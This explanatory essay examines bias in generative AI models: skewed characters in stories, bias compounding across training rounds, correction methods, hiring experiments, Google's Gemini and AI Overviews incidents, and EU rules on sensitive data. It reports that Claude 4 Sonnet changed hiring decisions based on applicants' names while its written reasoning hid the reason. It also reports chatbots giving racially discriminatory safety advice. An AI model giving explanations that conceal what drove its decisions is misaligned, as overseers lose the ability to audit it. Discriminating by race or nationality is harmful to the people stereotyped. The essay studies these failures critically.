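The skew increases greatly by the measure in the last column, but barely by the gap between the male and female percentages, which is 26.4 points in people's stories and 28.8 in the models'. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the models made fewer animals male than people did, and made hardly any female. For a parent who wants stories with girls in them, the fall in the female share from 13.4% to 2.8% matters most. Finkley and colleagues say that models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but that figure includes the models' stories about other destinations. For the river stories alone,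 the difference is just under fivefold.

The models also differed from one another. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, compared with 40.2% for the older GPT-4o. Mistral Medium 3.1 produced nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. OLMo 3 made only 3.2% of its animals female, but it gave few of its animals a sex. Of those, 22% were female, close to the figure for people.

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have almost erased female animals as a result. This is plausible, though outsiders can't check it. The researchers chose animal stories partly because they expected developers had not trained models to avoid bias in them. Models trained to use neutral wording for human characters may also use it for animals, but without the increase in female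 characters found in stories about occupations.

Walsh also says that the models are "amplifying our human biases", which fairly describes the last column when compared with these two samples of human writing. It isn't evidence that the outputs are more skewed than the training data, because nobody has counted the pronouns for animals in that data. The training data includes far more than children's books, and much ordinary writing calls an animal "it". The people surveyed were also readers of The Pudding, and more of them were women than men, so they don't represent everyone who writes stories.

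### When outputs become training data

Generated text and pictures end up on the web, where developers collect data for later models. If each model increases the skew a little, the next one starts with more skewed data. Suppose women are 20% of the surgeons in the original data and each model's outputs are as sharp as those at a temperature of 0.5. Women are then 5.9% of the surgeons in the first model's outputs. Their share in the second model's outputs depends on what data the developer trains it on.

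| Data for the second model | Women in that data | Women in its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model's outputs | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| Half outputs, half original data | 12.9% | 2.2% |
| Only original data | 20% | 5.9% |

Women almost disappear after two rounds of training on only generated pictures. If half of the data is always original, the skew gets worse at first and then levels off, and women can never fall below 10% of the data. Without any sharpening, the outputs would match the data and women's average share would stay at 20%.

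Rare cases can vanish by chance even when a model copies the shares in its training data exactly. If 1% of people in the data use a wheelchair and a developer generates 100 pictures of people with such a model, there is a 37% chance that none shows a wheelchair user. A second model trained only on those pictures could not learn to draw one. After two rounds of generating 100 pictures and training a new model on them, the chance that wheelchair users have disappeared is 53%. A group that makes up 20% of people would almost certainly still appear after both rounds. Real datasets have millions of pictures, so only very rare kinds of people, such as wheelchair users in an unusual job, are at risk of disappearing by chance alone.

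Experiments have tested parts of this loop. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when an organisation with too few records, such as a small hospital, uses a language model to generate more. The researchers gave four open models between 20 and 100 example records, some of them deliberately skewed, and had each model generate 5,000 new ones per test. Even mild skews in the examples distorted the new records. Classifiers trained on such records could treat the affected group less fairly in tests on real data.

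This single round shows that a skew can be passed on, but it doesn't show that the skew grows. Recasens and colleagues describe the output as a blend of the examples and what the model learned in pretraining. A skew in the examples may therefore be weaker in the new records if the model's pretraining favors the opposite pattern.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated rounds of generation without retraining. One model drew a person doing an activity or feeling an emotion, a second model described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from that description. This continued until the results stopped changing much or a set number of rounds had passed. Over the rounds, the people in the pictures tended to become younger. In the pictures of emotions, the share of people shown as female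 also tended to rise.

The drift could have happened without the bias growing in every round. The researchers told the second model to focus on the activity or emotion and ignore other aspects of the picture, in at most 60 words. If the description leaves out a person's age, the image model has to choose one again, and it will probably choose the age it usually draws. An older man could therefore turn into a young woman in one round and stay that way. The result is just as bad for someone who connects two models in a product, but including the person's age and sex in the description could be enough to fix it.

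### When people absorb the skew

People who use a model can also carry its biases back into the training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that users adopt a model's biases, make biased decisions as a result, and produce the text and ratings that train the next model. They cite a 2025 hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which participants chose between candidates using a model's recommendations. When the recommendations moderately favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group almost as strongly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious.

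Pictures can have a similar effect, as in the experiment where images of women lowered people's estimates of an occupation's average age. People writing stories with predictive text are also more likely, in some situations, to accept suggestions that fit gender stereotypes. Suggestions that go against a stereotype make their stories only slightly less stereotyped.

These findings support the first half of the argument better than the second. In the hiring experiment, people copied the model's bias but didn't add to it, and their resistance to extreme bias would limit its growth. A bias compounds only if it is larger after a full loop than before. Suppose a model favours one group by 10 percentage points, people copy 80% of that, and half of the next model's data comes from their decisions while the other half is balanced. The next model's data then has a skew of 4 points, so the bias will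 shrink with each round unless the model amplifies the skew in its data at least two and a half times.

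## What corrections at each stage achieve

Developers can correct a skew earliest in the training data. They can collect material from people missing from the data, change how much each group counts in training, or add altered copies of existing examples.

### Changing the training data

Only collecting new data can supply what nobody has put online, such as everyday speech in African American English (AAE). As with Maltese, a modest amount of good text may help a lot.

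Being in a dataset can also put people at risk. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a person's country of birth, language and contacts can help someone infer their immigration status, even if nobody recorded it. A government could then use the data to detain or deport them. Andrus and Villeneuve consider giving communities a part in governing the data as one safeguard. Such control is hard to keep after training, because deleting a document from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

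Rebalancing uses the existing data but changes how much each group counts. Each example's weight is its group's target share of the data divided by the group's current share. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of surgeons, of whom 170 are women, and the developer wants women and men to count equally. Each picture of a woman counts 0.5/0.17 = 2.9 times, and each picture of a man counts 0.5/0.83 = 0.6 times. The developer could instead discard 660 pictures of men, but that would leave only 340 in the dataset.

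If the model matches the weighted data, half of the surgeons it draws will be women. But it was still trained on pictures of only 170 women, so the women it draws may look more alike than the men. Any stereotypes in those pictures will also remain.

Identity swapping changes each group's associations in the data. For every caption about a woman, the developer adds a copy about a man, and vice versa. The table shows both methods applied to the earlier example of 1,000 captions, 50 of which mention a kitchen.

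| Captions | Share of women's that mention a kitchen | Share of men's that mention a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.75% (35 of 400) | 2.5% (15 of 600) |
| Rebalanced, with women's counted 1.5 times | 8.75% | 2.5% |
| With swapped copies added | 5% (50 of 1,000) | 5% (50 of 1,000) |

In this example, swapping removes the association completely, while rebalancing leaves it unchanged. Swapping works less well on real text. A program that replaces "she" with "he" will produce sentences about men giving birth, and it will miss clues to gender that aren't on its word list, such as names. For an image dataset, someone would have to change the picture as well as the caption. The awkward AAE translations used to test reward models show that dialect is even harder to swap. Swapping also teaches a model that the two groups are interchangeable, which is sometimes false.

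### Instructions that stop working

Few employers can retrain a commercial model, so they may tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models CVs that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or white person, or a man or a woman, and asked whether to interview the applicant. With short, simple prompts, the instructions reduced the gaps between groups to nearly zero.

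The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture. When given details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white applicants and women over men.

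This is the opposite of models' prejudice against AAE, so a model could favour an applicant because of a typically Black name and penalise the same person for writing in AAE. Meta's page included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing those phrases left gaps of a similar size.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a manager who checked the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

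The same weakness appears outside the United States. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese-language prompts and CVs in a standard Japanese format. All five favoured women, even when instructed to disregard the applicant's name and gender. The preference was slightly stronger for jobs in finance than in healthcare.

### Editing a model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. They used four open models, because this method requires access to the activations. It has three steps:

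1. Run the model on invented decisions about people from two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group.
2. Use the difference between the averages to define a direction, and find the midpoint between the groups along it.
3. When the model reads a real CV, move its activations to that midpoint.

If $v$ is the activations, $u$ is the direction (with length 1) and $b$ is the midpoint, the edit for one trait is

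$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v, u \rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction. If white names average a position of 3 and Black names average 1, every CV moves to 2, and the rest of the activations stay as they were. Like Sharma's adjuster for loan data, the edit shifts a revealing value instead of deleting it. In early trials, setting the position to zero stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

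The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black university, even though the researchers had found the directions using other text. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general ability, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

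The results cover two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. An employer that rents a closed model can't make the edit itself, so the model's developer would have to. Treating identical CVs equally also doesn't help people whose CVs are weaker because of past exclusion.

Directions other than those for race and gender may also matter. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies one for expertise, and pushing activations along it changed hiring decisions in every model tested. A developer can't simply neutralise this direction, because employers want a model to respond to expertise. If a name changes how the model represents an applicant's expertise, the correction has to remove that effect and keep the effect of the applicant's actual experience.

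### Hidden rewriting and Gemini in 2024

A company that runs an image generator can also correct its defaults by rewriting prompts. When a user asks for "a surgeon", the software might change this to "a female surgeon" half the time and "a male surgeon" the other half. If the model follows the prompt, half the surgeons will be women, whatever the training data contained. This is quick and needs no retraining, but it leaves the model's associations in place, so it doesn't change how the model poses the women.

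The software must also recognise requests where variety would be wrong. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers of the Second World War and got people of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Many commentators blamed hidden rewriting of prompts, though Google mentioned only "tuning".

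*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treats the pictures as one result of a wider failure to separate prejudice from legitimate distinctions. Its other examples are text answers in which Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China, and Claude said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

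### When groups should be treated differently

Most fairness tests can't detect such mistakes. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier tests of language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a fair model treats every group alike.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight new tests, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. For example, one asks which head covering a clothes shop that bans headwear might forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice. In the other half, the right answer treats both groups alike.

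Let $A$ be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and $W$ the number of times the model wrongly makes a distinction in the other 1,000. The two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 300 wrong ones scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.67 for contextual awareness. If it always made a distinction, and chose correctly whenever there was a right one to make, it would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one-third on both.

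The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular older tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models tended to have better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness on nearly every test. Some models correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but switched to "neither sex" when told to be fair. The exception was a test about which religious groups could more reasonably seek asylum, where such instructions helped. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led to more distinctions where none were justified.

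Four of the eight tests concern values instead of facts. One is about whether there should be more effort to raise a group's representation in an occupation, and a reader who opposes affirmative action will reject some of the "correct" answers. The fairness instructions lowered scores most on these tests, where a low score may reflect a different view of fairness. The wrong answers about who works in an occupation are false whatever one's view of fairness.

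Given these results, editing a model's activations to neutralise information about gender in every task might make the model worse at questions where gender matters. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to correct decisions, and their test of general ability wasn't designed to find this problem.

### Gemini in 2026

In August 2026, Google faced the opposite complaint, because its AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, distinguished between nationalities where they shouldn't have. A Reddit user found that searching for "I'm alone with an African" brought up advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if the searcher felt unsafe. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*.

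*Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the story reached the French press through a video posted on 23 August by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout. When she typed that she was alone with an Italian, the answer mentioned charm, but when she typed "an Algerian", it gave numbers for contacting the police. Google had already acknowledged on 20 August that such results were "not what they should be". By 26 August, the same searches brought up generic answers or requests for more context.

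Google said the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). This fits the fact that a search about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning after the searches about nationalities had become neutral. But the word "alone" can't explain why the answer about a Briton suggested a cup of tea. Nationality must have affected either the flag or the text that followed.

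Correcting this kind of search wouldn't remove the associations behind it, and other products make similar associations. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, tried variations of the phrase on three chatbots. All three tended to favour the Western nationalities tested over several African ones and presented Romani people as dangerous. Hajdari adds that ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when the statement was rephrased as a direct question, which may encourage a chatbot to generalise about a nationality.

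The web pages that a search answer draws on may also skew it. In July 2026, users complained that AI Overviews responded differently to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor. Google blamed the websites it had used as sources, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). If that is right, better training data would not have been enough to prevent the difference.

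### Finding bias without exposing people

Members of the public found both Gemini problems. Andrus and Villeneuve describe this as a common cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals report egregious discrimination, and the company improvises a fix. To find a problem sooner, the company usually has to compare results between groups, so it needs to know who belongs to which group.

Matched-prompt experiments avoid this requirement because the researcher chooses the name or dialect in each prompt. But they can't show whether real users get worse service, because real users also differ in what they ask about and how they write.

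Companies rarely have the data for that comparison. European privacy law restricts the collection of sensitive data such as race and religion, and many legal departments advise against asking for it anywhere. Customers may distrust a company that asks. A company also takes a legal risk by looking, because once it knows about discrimination it may be liable for failing to correct it. Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways to get the data:

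| Method | Accuracy | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Usually the best | Many won't answer |
| Pay someone to label them | Lower | Too expensive for large datasets; some traits, such as sexuality, aren't visible |
| Predict the trait with software | Often the lowest | People may not know about it; errors can bias the results |

Asking people about a trait gives them the most control over their data. Predicting the trait is the most common method, because it takes few resources and the law often restricts it less than asking.

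Wrong group labels make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model gives one group a correct answer 10 percentage points less often than everyone else, and software correctly labels 85% of the people in each group. If the groups are the same size, the measured gap is 7 points, because 15% of the people given each label belong to the other group. If the disadvantaged group is only 10% of users, 39% of the people labelled as members are members, and the measured gap falls to 3.7 points. Estimated labels therefore work worst for small groups, which are also most likely to be missing from the training data.

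### The EU's exception for sensitive data

Article 10(5) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act was meant to ease this dilemma. It let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive personal data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sensitive data includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. It doesn't include sex or age, so a company can compare men with women under the ordinary data-protection rules.

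In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and loosening its standard. In January 2026, two EU data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict standard and clearly limiting the exception's scope, according to the National Law Review. The final agreement restored the strict necessity standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

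The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moves the exception for using sensitive data to a new Article 4a. Under that article, providers of high-risk systems may use such data only "exceptionally" and with safeguards. The first condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*. The amendments extend the legal basis for using sensitive data, but only where this is strictly necessary, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

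The first condition may be hard to apply. A regulator could argue that the developer can detect the bias using matched prompts with invented names, without anyone's personal data. The developer could reply that tests based on names, dialect and stated identity often give contradictory results, so only data about real users can show who is worse off.

Many developers also have longer to prepare, because the same amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

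### What should the outputs match?

Even with perfect measurements, a developer has to decide what to correct the outputs towards.

Developers' filters and people's captioning habits shape the training data, and leaving a model's output alone preserves their effects. The argument for matching the data anyway is that a model that reproduces its sources adds no skew of its own, which keeps the developer's opinions out, and that anyone with access to the data can check this.

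Matching a generator's outputs to the population gives accurate information to someone simulating a workforce or illustrating a report about one. The case for matching is weaker for fiction, and a generator that copies workforce figures will keep showing children that few surgeons are women.

Supporters of an ideal, such as equal numbers, argue that pictures can change people's beliefs, as the image-search experiment about age showed. A company whose pictures reach millions of people arguably shouldn't reinforce a pattern it considers unjust. Critics object that a few companies would be choosing the ideal for everyone, often without telling them.

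The US government has taken up that objection. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It criticised diversity goals for distorting facts, citing a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The order applies to government purchases and expresses reluctance to regulate models sold to the public.

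This objection is strong for historical pictures and other requests with a factual answer. It is weaker for a prompt like "a surgeon", because a model has to produce some proportion of women and no proportion is neutral. The order's objection is mainly to judgements that developers build in without the user's knowledge. Showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them change it would address much of that objection, and would have made Gemini's mistake easier to understand.

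Wang and colleagues would base the target on the type of request. A question of fact should get the factual answer, and a question of value requires the developer to state which values the model applies. For requests that could be either, they favour giving the user a choice. For example, Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify a sex.

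Two translations cover that case, but a picture also shows age, race, clothing and much else. An image service could offer several pictures and let the user pick, as many already do. But if the model draws an engineer as a woman 10% of the time, a set of four pictures will show only men in 66% of cases, so the developer would still have to decide how varied the four should be.
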